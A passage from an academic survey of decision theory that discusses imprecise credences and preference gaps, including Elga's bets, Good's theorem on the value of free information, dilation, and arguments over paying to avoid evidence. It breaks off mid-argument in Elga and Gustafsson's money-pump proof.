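Under Γ-maximin, Sally must reject Bet B whether or not she has rejected Bet A, given her range of 10% to 80%. Mahtani considers a different comparison. Under the rule, an agent should reject Bet B when it is offered alone but accept it after accepting Bet A. She replies that these choices differ in their lowest expected value, which the agent cares about. They also differ in money, since Bet B is a hedge only for an agent that holds Bet A.

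### Choices made on a whim

Mahtani's doubts about self-prediction count against every reply to Elga that relies on looking ahead. She compares agents with imprecise credences to someone who glances at a large jar of sweets and can win it by correctly saying whether it contains at least 150. The person will give an answer but could easily have given the other one on the same evidence.

She requires an adequate rule of choice to respect this instability and to imply that rejecting both of Elga's bets is irrational. Γ-maximin and the midpoint rule fail the first condition because they fix how the agent bets. Permissive rules fail the second. The narrowing proposal fails the first once we extend it to choices at different times, as the lost tickets show.

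The two remaining proposals appeal to planning and to sequences. Mahtani suggests that some series of choices might call for a plan, or count as a single sequence, while others don't. If this is true of Elga's bets but not of the lost tickets, an agent can choose on a whim in most cases but still has to coordinate its choices about Elga's bets. The case of Sally remains a problem for both proposals, and Mahtani doesn't claim to solve it.

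Mahtani's first condition is questionable because it describes how ordinary people bet, while Elga's argument concerns perfectly rational agents, who might follow a rule that most people don't. She also allows for exceptions, such as an agent that always accepts a bet when its evidence and preferences don't settle whether to take it. That agent has imprecise credences but behaves predictably, and it accepts both of Elga's bets. An agent that always rejects bets in such cases is just as predictable, so being able to predict one's choices isn't enough to avoid rejecting both.

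Mahtani argues that precise credences don't easily solve the problem either. If an agent with precise probabilities can still bet erratically, precision doesn't explain why the agent wouldn't reject both bets. If precise probabilities guarantee stable betting, then requiring them makes almost everyone irrational almost all the time. Elga could accept this for a demanding ideal of rationality. But Mahtani thinks rejecting both bets is irrational in the everyday sense, and an ideal that nobody meets doesn't explain why ordinary people would avoid rejecting both.

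### Changing one's mind

Sarah Moss argued in 2015 that rejecting two jointly favourable offers can be an ordinary change of mind. In an example that Lennertz quotes, your elderly mother must move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. You decide that she would be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets, which she could use, for 5,000 air miles. The next morning, without new evidence, you come to think she would be happier with your sister. You then refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets, because you will need the miles to visit her. Accepting both trades would have left you one bus ticket better off. Moss thinks your choices are rational even if you knew that both offers were coming.

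In Moss's account, an agent with imprecise credences identifies with one probability function when it acts. It may later identify with another, but it usually can't do so quickly and without effort. Elga's agent is offered Bet B immediately after Bet A, so if it rejects Bet A by identifying with a probability of 70%, it will normally still identify with that probability when offered Bet B, and must accept it. Moss can therefore agree that rejecting both bets is usually irrational, while denying that a foreseeable missed gain is enough to make it irrational. Mahtani finds this persuasive but thinks Elga's problem survives, because Elga can stipulate that the offers come close together and concern something hardly worth agonizing over.

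Moss doesn't say exactly what identifying with a function involves. Lennertz explains it as acceptance, the attitude of taking something for granted in a particular inquiry. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it, and an engineer can accept Newton's laws when calculating where a projectile will land. In the same way, an agent whose credence in rain runs from 10% to 80% can accept a probability of 50% when choosing what to wear. This answers Elga's objection to narrowing, because acceptance can depend on practical needs and the agent's beliefs about rain stay as imprecise as before.

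Lennertz allows that an agent might be able to switch quickly between probabilities, but considers it irrational within one inquiry because someone who keeps switching is too divided to deliberate and act. This suggests that Sally should accept Bet B after rejecting Bet A on the assumption that rain is likely. If she is offered only Bet B, she is free to assume that rain is unlikely and reject it. Her credences and desires are the same in both situations, but she accepts different assumptions about rain.

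Elga could repeat his question about plans and ask why Sally shouldn't change her assumption if she doesn't mind doing so. Lennertz answers that constant switching would make deliberation impossible. This gives her a reason to have stable assumptions in general, but it is less clear whether this gives her a reason not to switch once, when she has only one decision left.

The next table shows what the main proposals imply for Sally if her range runs from 10% to 80%.

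| Proposal | May she reject Bet B after rejecting Bet A? | May she reject Bet B if it comes alone? | Must an agent predict its response to Bet B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | No | Yes | No |
| Planning | No | Yes | No |
| Sequences | Yes, but the sequence is irrational | Yes | No |
| Rinard | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | No |
| Sud | Yes | Yes | No |
| Levi; Bradley and Steele | Yes | Yes | No |
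| Γ-maximin with foresight | She must | She must | Yes |
| Moss; Lennertz | Usually not | Yes | No |

### A test with two draws from an urn

Bradley tests the rules of Moss, Rinard and Sud on another pair of choices. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Before either draw, the agent chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue for the first marble. It then chooses between a bet against blue and a bet against red for the second. Each winning bet pays one unit. If b is the probability of blue, the bets have the following values.

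| Choice | Bet | Expected value | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First | Blue | b | 0 |
| Second | Not blue | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Second | Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bets with known chances, Red and Not red. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern, and writers often use it to motivate imprecise credences. But preferring Red to Blue requires b to be below 1/3, and preferring Not red to Not blue requires it to be above 1/3. No single function supports both preferences, so Rinard's and Sud's rules can't justify them. An agent of Moss's kind would have to switch functions systematically between the offers.

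At exactly 1/3, the agent is indifferent both times and could choose Red and Not red. Bradley answers that a real preference for known chances should persist if the prize for Blue rises slightly, whereas this indifference wouldn't. He concludes that these rules fail here because of the same feature that lets them handle Elga's bets. Γ-maximin, with or without foresight, selects Red and Not red.

A weaker rule, which forbids a sequence only if another has a higher expected value on every function, does better with the original bets. The pair Red and Not red is worth 1 whatever b is. Blue and Not red are worth b + 2/3, and Red and Not blue are worth 4/3 − b, so neither pair is worth more than 1 at every b. The rule therefore permits Red and Not red. It still forbids rejecting both of Elga's bets, because rejecting both is worth 0 and accepting both is worth 5.

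Increasing the prize for Blue to 1 + ε changes this. Blue and Not blue are then together worth

b(1 + ε) + (1 − b) = 1 + εb,

which is more than 1 whenever b is above zero. If the agent knows that the urn contains at least one blue marble, even the weaker rule forbids Red and Not red. A rule can permit them and still forbid rejecting Elga's bets if it compares actual payoffs instead of expected values. Elga's two bets together pay $5 whatever happens, while Blue and Not blue can both lose because they depend on different marbles. Bradley himself mentions the separate draws as a possible line of defence for the rules he criticizes.

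Lennertz defends Moss by treating the two choices from the urn as different inquiries. An agent that prefers known chances can cautiously assume that blue is unlikely when considering a bet on it, and likely when considering a bet against it. Lennertz denies that Elga's two bets are different inquiries in this way. But rejecting a bet leaves Sally with a known result, while accepting it exposes her to an unknown chance of losing. The same caution would lead her to assume that rain is likely when considering Bet A and unlikely when considering Bet B, and so to reject both.

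The dispute remains open. Elga has withdrawn his claim about Γ-maximin but not his conclusion, and forum discussion in 2026 was still about whether knowing that Bet B is coming can make Bet A obligatory. Bradley points out that precise credences can't justify the preference for known chances either, so his test gives no reason to return to them. Mahtani sees no easy solution, because keeping imprecise credences by appealing to plans or sequences requires answering Elga's argument about Sally, and giving them up means calling much ordinary behaviour irrational.

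## Free information for an agent with preference gaps

An agent that rejects both of Elga's bets misses a sure gain because each rejection was open to it at the time. When choices are open, learning something before choosing can also be worse for an agent than choosing without learning it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this can't happen to an agent with complete preferences and precise credences. His proof fails for agents with preference gaps, even if their credences are precise.

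### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one act from a list and can first learn, for free, which of several possibilities is true. By Good's theorem, an expected utility maximizer with precise credences never expects to do worse by learning this first. Torsell (2024), *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

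Information is free if getting it doesn't change how good any outcome is. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of learning who the murderer is before deciding whether to read a detective novel. This information isn't free, because it spoils the novel. The theorem also assumes that the agent will update its credences by conditionalization and then choose rationally.

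To prove it, let v(a, k) be the probability of possibility k multiplied by the expected utility of act a if k is true. The expected utility of a is then the sum of v(a, k) over all k. An agent that doesn't look picks one act for every possibility, and an agent that looks picks the best act for each:

Without looking: maxₐ Σₖ v(a, k)

After looking: Σₖ maxₐ v(a, k)

Let a* be the best act without looking. The agent can still choose a* after looking, so maxₐ v(a, k) ≥ v(a*, k) for every k. Summing over k shows that looking is worth at least as much as not looking, and worth more if no single act is best for every k.

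For example, suppose a fair coin selects either an urn of ten black marbles or an urn of ten white ones, and a bet on the next marble drawn gains 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white. An agent that bets without knowing which urn was selected expects to gain 1. If the agent can learn this before betting, it will bet only if the marbles are black, so it expects to gain 1.5.

The proof uses the same utility function to evaluate looking now and to predict the later choice. The term maxₐ v(a, k) is the value of looking and finding k only if the agent then takes the act that this function ranks highest. An agent with preference gaps has several utility functions. It may take an act that only some of them rank highest after one discovery, and an act that only others rank highest after another.

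### Looking inside the boxes

This matters in a puzzle by Caspar Hare, which Doody retells in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. A fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. Someone then adds $20 to one of the boxes. The agent has a preference gap between the holidays, and adding $20 to either one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Hare asks which box the agent should take without knowing which holiday is in which box.

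Now suppose someone offers to open both boxes before the agent chooses. This report adds the offer and the verdicts on it below to Hare's and Doody's discussions of the puzzle. With the boxes closed, there is a strong case for taking the one with the $20. But if the agent sees a skiing holiday with $20 and a beach holiday without it, it has a preference gap between them and may choose the beach holiday, forgoing the $20.

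In the two-criteria example, two states are equally likely. Option f gives A in the first state and B in the second, while option g gives B− in the first and A− in the second. Without learning the state, an agent can only choose f or g. If it learns the state first, it chooses between A and B− in the first state and between B and A− in the second, so it has four possible policies.

| Policy | First state | Second state | Average on each criterion | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
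|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | A | B | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| g | B− | A− | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Always the A-type option | A | A− | (9.5, 0) | 3.8 | 4.75 | 5.7 |
| Always the B-type option | B− | B | (0, 9.5) | 5.7 | 4.75 | 3.8 |

Without looking, the agent must choose f, because f scores 5 and g scores 4.5 at every weight. After looking, it has a preference gap between the options in either state, so every choice is permissible and it may end up following g. Choosing f without looking guarantees an unsoured option, but after looking the agent may take a soured one, even though it can see which option is unsoured.

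Good's theorem still holds at each weight. At a weight of 0.4, the best policy is to always take the B-type option, which scores 0.7 more than f. At 0.6, always taking the A-type option gains the same amount. At 0.5, f is still best and looking adds nothing. Looking would therefore never lower the expected score if the same weight also determined the later choice.

Bradley and Steele describe the corresponding problem for imprecise credences in terms of a committee. Each member would want the evidence if that member alone made the later choice. But the committee makes that choice together, and its members don't know how they will resolve their disagreements.

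The harm is harder to see here than in a money pump. Suppose the agent looks, finds that the first state is true and takes B−. It could have had A, but it doesn't prefer A to B−. Its choice also fits the policy of always taking the B-type option, which is not worse than f. Whether it has followed g depends on what it would have done in the other state. The harm appears only in the average over both states, or over many similar choices.

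### Whether the agent must prefer f

This drawback matters only if the agent should prefer f to g before it looks, and philosophers dispute whether it should. One argument for the preference uses a third option, h, which gives A− in the first state and B− in the second. The agent prefers f to h because f gives it something better in each state. Since g and h offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should be indifferent between them, and so should prefer f to g.

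Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend this verdict by looking at the criteria behind the gap. On the first criterion, f gives 10 points more than g in the first state and 9 fewer in the second. On the second criterion, f gives 9 fewer in the first state and 10 more in the second. Each criterion therefore favours f overall.

The opposing view is what Doody calls the Never Worse Principle. If an agent knows that one option won't turn out worse than another, rationality doesn't require it to prefer the other. Whichever state is true, the agent doesn't prefer what f gives to what g gives, so on this view it may take g. Supporters of this principle should deny that g and h are equally good, because the agent knows that in either state it has a preference gap between their outcomes.

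If they are right, free information may do no harm here, since an agent with no preference between f and g loses nothing by its own standards if it follows g. But the two-criteria agent compares options by their average scores, so it prefers f to g.

One argument for the Never Worse Principle is that an agent may defer to its fully informed self, which would have no preference between f and g. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference isn't always rational. Suppose one gamble gives A+ if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and another gives the reverse. A fully informed agent would prefer one gamble to the other, but an uninformed agent should be indifferent.

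A drawback of this reply is that the agent may have a reason to stay uninformed if it is right to prefer f now and knows it will lose this preference once informed.

### What each chooser does with the offer

A myopic chooser loses nothing by looking, so it may accept the offer and then end up following g. A naive chooser rejects g at the start, but it may look while planning to follow f, then reconsider once it knows the state and take a soured option.

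A sophisticated chooser that uses the lottery rule needs to know how it would make the later choice. If it would take the A-type option with probability q in either state, looking scores 5.7 − 1.9q at a weight of 0.4 and 3.8 + 1.9q at a weight of 0.6. When q is between about 0.37 and 0.63, both scores are below 5, the score for not looking, so the agent must refuse to look. With a fair coin, looking scores 4.75 at every weight, and the agent should give up as much as a quarter of a point to avoid it. An agent that always takes the A-type option has a preference gap between looking and not looking, so it may do either.

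Precautionary backward induction forbids looking, whatever the value of q. Not looking leads to f. Looking can lead to g, which is worse than f, and no permissible outcome of looking is better than f. The agent has a preference gap between f and each of the two policies that always take the same type.

The verdict changes if the agent has to pay to avoid the information. Suppose the fee takes k points off both criteria. If k is below 0.5, paying leads to f minus the fee, which is still better than g but worse than f without the fee. Looking can lead to either g or f, so each option has a possible outcome that is worse than one of the other's, and precaution forbids neither. If k is 0.5 or more, the outcome of paying is no longer better than g, and the agent must look.

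An agent that must refuse information when there is no penalty for refusing may accept it when the penalty is a hundredth of a point. This is odd, since such a small penalty barely affects what the agent stands to gain or lose. It happens because precaution depends only on whether the agent prefers one outcome to another, not on how much.

The case for precaution is also weaker here than in the souring tree. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson derives precaution by starting with a series of choices that seems irrational once the agent has completed it. Looking and then taking B− isn't clearly such a series, because it also fits an acceptable policy. His narrower precaution rule doesn't apply either, since looking leads to one of two later choices, depending on the state.

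### A result for permissive rules

Bradley and Steele prove a general result about free evidence for agents with imprecise credences and a single utility function. They use a version of maximality that leaves open how the agent will choose later. For each probability function, they list every expected value that looking at the evidence could have, given the choices that would be permissible afterwards. One option beats another only if its lowest expected value is above the other's highest under every probability function.

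They show that looking is always permissible under this rule. The acts that a given function ranks highest after each discovery are all permissible later, so the list for that function includes the value of choosing them. By Good's theorem, this value is at least as high as that of not looking, so not looking can't beat looking. The rule may still permit the agent to pay to avoid the evidence.

They expect the result to extend to agents with several utility functions, and it holds for f and g. At a weight of 0.4, looking scores from 3.8 to 5.7, depending on the policy, and not looking scores 5. The highest score for looking is 5 at a weight of 0.5 and 5.7 at a weight of 0.6. Not looking therefore doesn't beat looking, and if there is a small fee for not looking, the agent may either pay it or look.

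Bradley and Steele conclude that a good decision rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but should never require the agent to avoid it. By this standard, they prefer giving up completeness to giving up independence, the axiom that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which one is better. An agent that violates independence can prefer X to Y but prefer a chance of Y to the same chance of X. The agent may then have to pay not to learn whether the chance has come up, because it would choose X if it learned that the chance had come up.

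Precaution fails their standard when refusing is free. The lottery rule also fails it for an agent that knows it would toss a fair coin, and requires this agent to pay to refuse. At every weight, the agent expects to do worse by looking, so it seems unreasonable to insist that looking be permissible. Bradley and Steele's result depends on treating the later choice as completely open. They acknowledge that if a committee's members know how it resolves disagreements, they may all agree not to look. Refusing the information is likewise a sensible response to how the coin-tosser settles its choices.

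| Chooser or rule | If refusing to look is free | If refusing has a very small fee | May it follow g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | May look | Looks | Yes |
| Naive | May look | Looks | Yes |
| Lottery rule, with a fair coin | Must refuse | Must pay | No |
| Precaution | Must refuse | May pay or look | Only if there is a fee |
| Bradley and Steele's rule | May look or refuse | May pay or look | Yes |
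| Resolute | May look or refuse | Looks | No |

### Fixing a policy before looking

A resolute chooser avoids the problem by choosing among the four policies before it looks. It rejects g because it prefers f, and it sticks to whichever of the other three it picks. If it must pay a fee to refuse the information, it looks, because it can then follow f without paying.

Ye defends a general principle of this kind in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. More informative evidence makes more policies available, just as looking here increases their number from two to four. Ye therefore argues that an agent certain to follow the policy that is best from its point of view before it receives the evidence should find more evidence at least as preferable as less.

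For agents whose preferences don't rank every policy, Ye requires that adding options never makes an impermissible option permissible. Maximality meets this condition, so g, which is impermissible when f is the only other policy, is still impermissible when there are four policies.

With preference gaps, however, this supports a weaker conclusion than Ye's. A resolute agent may decide always to take the A-type option, and it has a preference gap between that policy and f. The condition guarantees that the agent won't follow a policy it has already ruled out, so the information is harmless, but the condition doesn't show that looking is at least as preferable as not looking.

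The reply also depends on the agent keeping to its policy. Ye doesn't claim that rational agents must do this, and reports that the main objection to resolute choice is that it can require agents to act against their preferences. That objection is no stronger here than it was against Sally's plan to accept Bet B.

Separability is a more serious obstacle, as it was for Sally. If the first state is true, an agent that planned to follow f must refuse B−, while an agent that planned always to take the B-type option must accept it, even though the two agents differ only in their plans.

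An agent can also avoid g without making a plan. If it always settles gaps as if its weight were 0.4, it takes the B-type option in both states. Its choices in the two states only have to be consistent with each other.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, suggest replacing the advice to look before you leap with advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is then rational only when it is a way of doing this. This helps explain why the coin-tosser does badly. If it takes f without looking, it gets A exactly when A is the unsoured option, and B exactly when B is. If it looks and then tosses a coin, the type it gets no longer depends on the state, so it takes the soured option half the time.

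## Evidence that makes credences less precise

Free information can also harm an agent that cares only about money, if its credences are imprecise. Some evidence widens an agent's range of probabilities for a claim, whatever it turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call this dilation.

### A fair coin and an uncertain claim

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5. Let U be a claim the agent knows little about, such as that some distant planet has life. The agent's probabilities for U range from 0.1 to 0.9. The coin has nothing to do with U, so every probability function in the agent's set treats heads and U as independent.

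Someone who knows both facts now offers to tell the agent whether "heads" and U have the same truth value. The answer will be "same" if both are true or both are false, and "different" otherwise. Take a function that gives U the probability u. By independence, it gives the four possibilities these probabilities:

| | U is true | U is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | u/2 (same) | (1 − u)/2 (different) |
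| Tails | u/2 (different) | (1 − u)/2 (same) |

The probability of "same" is u/2 + (1 − u)/2 = 1/2, whatever u is. Conditionalizing on each answer gives

P(heads | same) = (u/2) ÷ (1/2) = u

P(heads | different) = ((1 − u)/2) ÷ (1/2) = 1 − u.

Both u and 1 − u range from 0.1 to 0.9. Whichever answer the agent hears, its probability for heads therefore changes from exactly 0.5 to that whole range.

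The range is the same in both cases, but the order of the functions within it is reversed. The function with u = 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after "same" and 0.1 after "different", and the function with u = 0.1 does the opposite. For each function, the two probabilities average 0.5.

The answer is no evidence about U, since P(U | same) and P(U | different) both equal u, so U keeps its range. After "same", heads and U are either both true or both false, so they must have the same probability, and heads has to take on U's range. If the agent instead kept heads at 0.5, U would have to move to 0.5 as well, and the agent would have gained a precise opinion about life on another planet from a coin toss.

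Elga and Gustafsson report that Roger White argued in 2009 that a case of this kind leads to foreseeable changes of belief that violate a version of the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that one's present beliefs should agree with those one expects to have later. The best answer to why an agent that knows it will soon have a range from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't adopt that range now is that the range leaves out how the functions swap places. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proves that agents with coherent imprecise credences do defer to their better-informed selves, in a sense he calls S-Trust. He concludes that this is one way in which they value evidence, but it doesn't follow that they will always choose to have it.

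### When dilation occurs

Seidenfeld and Wasserman define dilation as occurring when, for every possible result of an observation, the bounds on a claim's probability given that result strictly contain its earlier bounds. Not every loss of precision meets this definition. Suppose the agent's probabilities for U ran only from 0.6 to 0.9. Its probabilities for heads would then run from 0.6 to 0.9 after "same" and from 0.1 to 0.4 after "different". Both ranges are wider than the original single value of 0.5, but neither contains it, so the agent would have learned something about which way the coin probably landed.

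The difference is whether the agent can tell which way the evidence points. "Same" supports heads if u is above 0.5, counts against it if u is below 0.5, and is irrelevant if u is exactly 0.5. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 includes all three possibilities. Seidenfeld and Wasserman study the general conditions under which dilation occurs and identify sets of probability functions around the uniform distribution for which it does not. They think dilation matters for robust Bayesian inference, in which statisticians use a set of probability functions instead of just one.

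In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that this loss of precision conflicts with Good's result that free information is worth having before deciding. In *Divisive conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measure how large dilation can be and show that in some robust Bayesian models it also appears in the long run, so more data won't always remove it.

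### Paying not to hear the answer

Now let someone offer the agent a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. At a probability p for heads, the bet is worth

10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8.

Before the answer, p is 0.5 and the bet is worth $1, so any rule for imprecise credences discussed so far requires the agent to accept it. After either answer, the bet is worth between −$6.20 and $8.20.

Γ-maximin, which compares options by their lowest expected values, then requires the agent to decline the bet, because −6.20 is below 0. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it will decline and get nothing if it hears the answer first, but will accept a bet worth $1 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay any amount under $1 not to hear the answer.

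Suppose the agent pays 50 cents and accepts the bet. It gains $9.50 or loses $8.50. If it had heard the answer for free and still accepted the bet, it would have gained $10 or lost $8. It is 50 cents worse off however the coin landed, so its outcome is dominated.

A resolute chooser would hear the answer and accept the bet as planned. A naive chooser using Γ-maximin would refuse to pay because it intends to accept the bet whatever it hears, but it would decline the bet after hearing the answer.

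The table shows why the rule's verdict changes. It lists the plans the agent could follow after hearing the answer, with each plan's expected value before the agent hears the answer.

| Plan | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only after "same" | −3.1 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Bet only after "different" | 4.1 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

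Betting after "same" is worth 9u − 4, and betting after "different" is worth 5 − 9u. Each bet is risky on its own, but their values add up to 1 at every u, so each hedges the other, as Elga's two bets do. Here, though, the answer removes one of the bets before the agent chooses. Bradley accordingly notes that sophisticated Γ-maximin has trouble with the value of information.

In the same example, the rule violates independence. After "same", the agent prefers declining to betting. Before the answer, it prefers the plan of betting after either answer, whose lowest value is 1, to the plan of betting only after "different", whose lowest value is −3.1. The two plans differ only in what the agent does after "same".

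Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also gave examples in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) where agents with imprecise credences in effect pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele use a case close to one of theirs. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten marbles in each, but the agent doesn't know how many of each colour are in either urn. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability of black is 0.5 until the agent learns which urn was selected, and then it can be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white therefore has an expected value of exactly 1 before the agent learns this, and anywhere from −1 to 3 afterwards. The Γ-maximin chooser would pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

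### What changes under maximality

An agent that follows maximality also accepts the bet if it hasn't heard the answer. After either answer, betting is better on some functions and declining is better on others, so the agent may do either. It can therefore follow any of the four plans, including never betting, which is worse at every u than always betting.

Whether it should avoid the answer depends on what it expects to do afterwards. If it would accept the bet with probability q after either answer, hearing the answer is worth

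q(9u − 4) + q(5 − 9u) = q

at every u. Not hearing it is worth 1. Under the lottery rule, the agent must therefore refuse the answer unless it is certain to bet, and should pay anything under 1 − q to avoid it. An agent that tosses a fair coin would pay almost 50 cents.

An agent that follows Bewley's inertia rule would pay as much as the Γ-maximin chooser if it looks ahead and its status quo is having no bet. It would decline the bet after either answer, because accepting is better under some functions but not all. It has a preference gap at that point, but it can predict its choice exactly. By contrast, if an agent would always bet after "same" and never after "different", hearing the answer is worth between −3.1 and 4.1 to it, so it may choose either to hear the answer or not.

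Precaution forbids hearing the answer when refusing is free, because hearing it could lead to never betting and couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to the original bet. If refusing costs a little, Precaution permits either choice, as in the example with two states and two criteria.

In Bradley and Steele's version of maximality, which leaves the later choice open, the agent may hear the answer or pay to avoid it, even $1 or more, but never has to avoid it. They work this out for the urns with a committee of two: Mrs Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr White, who is sure that they are all in the second. For Mrs Black, learning which urn was selected could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on how the committee bets after each result. Paying a small fee δ and betting without learning is worth 1 − δ, which is between her worst and best results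 from learning, so neither option beats the other. The same holds for Mr White.

### Whether paying is a defect

One argument against paying to avoid evidence is that the agent could simply ignore evidence that doesn't help. Bradley and Steele say it is hard to see how avoiding free evidence could be worth the money. They also mention A. J. Ayer's view that a successful account of scientific method should advise scientists to seek free evidence. In the coin example, an agent who hears the answer and bets anyway does better than one who pays not to hear it, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

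To ignore the answer, the agent would have to bet even though its choice rule, applied to its beliefs after hearing the answer, requires it to decline. A resolute chooser can do that. A sophisticated chooser predicts that it will decline, and by every function in its set, hearing the answer and then declining is worth $1 less than not hearing it. So it does better to pay 50 cents to avoid hearing the answer, much as Ulysses does better to have himself tied to the mast.

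Bradley and Steele make this comparison too, but it also suggests what is troubling about the coin case. The sirens' song corrupts Ulysses's judgement, so he has good reason to guard against what he will want when he hears it. The agent with the coin, by contrast, has learned a truth, updated on it correctly and kept the same desires and choice rule. If it has reason to guard against its later choice, something must be wrong with that rule or with the credences it uses.

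One could instead deny that the evidence is free, by counting evidence as free under a given theory only if an agent following that theory wouldn't pay to avoid it. Bradley and Steele reject this because it would make the principle against paying to avoid free evidence trivial, and because Good's definition of free evidence makes sense for many theories of choice.

They present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise credences can be rational, and every plausible rule for choosing with imprecise credences allows such payments. They reject a choice rule only if it requires agents to avoid evidence, which amounts to weakening the first claim and keeping the other two. Γ-maximin fails even this weaker test. They also argue that no rule can do better than maximality here, because rules for imprecise credences that satisfy completeness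 violate independence instead.

Their defence works best for an agent that has no idea how it will choose later. If an agent knows it will decline, out of inertia or caution, then hearing the answer is worse according to every function in its set, and permission to hear it is of no use. Ignorance can also be the better choice for an agent with precise credences. Good's theorem assumes that an agent is certain it will update correctly, and Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent who lacks this certainty can be rationally required to turn down free information. This supports the idea that avoiding evidence can be sensible given what one expects to do with it, but it doesn't excuse the Γ-maximin chooser, which expects to update correctly and still pays to avoid the evidence.

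### The dispute among economists

Economists call an agent ambiguity-averse if it prefers bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones, as many people do in Ellsberg's urn problems. Γ-maximin is one rule they use to model such agents. Many economists regard this preference for known chances as rational and drop Savage's sure-thing principle to allow it. Under that principle, a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on what happens in cases where both have the same result.

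Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that it is a mistake to treat Ellsberg choices as rational. If they are rational, they say, then so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or being swayed by sunk costs.

The coin example suggests how the two charges are connected. Suppose the agent hears "same" and wants a reason to accept the bet. Before the answer, the plan of betting after either answer had a higher minimum than betting only after "different". But this comparison depends on what the agent would have won or lost after "different", which it now knows wasn't the answer. If it counts those results, it responds to something that can no longer happen. Otherwise, it will decline the bet, and it has reason to avoid the answer.

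Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the "beliefs" in models of ambiguity aversion aren't beliefs as economists usually understand them, because the models lack a useful account of updating. They explain Ellsberg's results as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it is wise to be wary of bets with unknown chances. People carry this caution into experiments where nobody has manipulated the odds.

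Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories of ambiguity aversion don't show Ellsberg choices to be rational. He thinks that a rational agent facing unknown chances tries to choose robustly, not to avoid ambiguity. Whether a choice is robust depends on the context, so he argues that such an agent may legitimately violate the usual conditions of consistency between choices. This would help to explain why a bet can be acceptable as part of a plan but not alone, though an exploiter who controls the context could still profit from the agent.

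Sujoy Mukerji also replied in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modelling*, arguing that Ellsberg's examples are too narrow a basis for judging why reasonable people find ambiguity-sensitive preferences appealing, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein underrate how well such preferences explain economic behaviour. The second point doesn't bear on whether the preferences are rational, because a model of a common mistake can also predict people's choices well.

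In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a weakness of Bayesian methods, which don't specify what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Both sides therefore accept part of the motive for imprecise credences, but they disagree about whether it justifies choosing in ways that make information unwelcome.

### A reversal that the agent can foresee

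Elga and Gustafsson turn this kind of aversion to information into a money pump. The earlier results they list apply to narrower groups of agents. Seidenfeld's 1988 argument needs assumptions about lotteries with known chances and a strong form of backward induction, which assumes that an agent will choose rationally even after a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of a dominated sequence involves a naive chooser, and they claim that sophisticated choice avoids that result. Epstein and Le Breton's 1993 theorem assumes a modified version of Savage's axioms.

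To avoid deciding how to represent imprecise beliefs, Elga and Gustafsson state their assumptions in terms of preferences alone. The first part of the argument has these premises:

- The agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on U, and a bet against heads to a bet against U, where all four bets have the same prizes.
- Its preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so when it gets new evidence.
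- Its preferences between outcomes don't change, and it knows all this and which decisions it faces.
- Once it has learned something, its preferences between acts depend only on what those acts lead to in the states that remain possible. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination.

They illustrate the last premise with a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500. Someone who learns that the number was either 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by what they pay for 5 and 18 and ignore the other 498 numbers. The premise is weaker than the sure-thing principle, because it concerns preferences after the evidence arrives. An argument that assumed the sure-thing principle would persuade few defenders of ambiguity aversion, since they already reject it.

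The proof uses the same question as the coin example. If the answer is "same", a bet on heads and a bet on U pay the same in every remaining state, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the bets against heads and against U. If the answer is "different", a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet against U does, and a bet on U pays exactly when a bet against heads does. By completeness, one of two things must then be true after "different":

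- The agent finds the bet on U at least as good as the bet on heads. It then finds the bet on U at least as good after either answer, although it now prefers the bet on heads.
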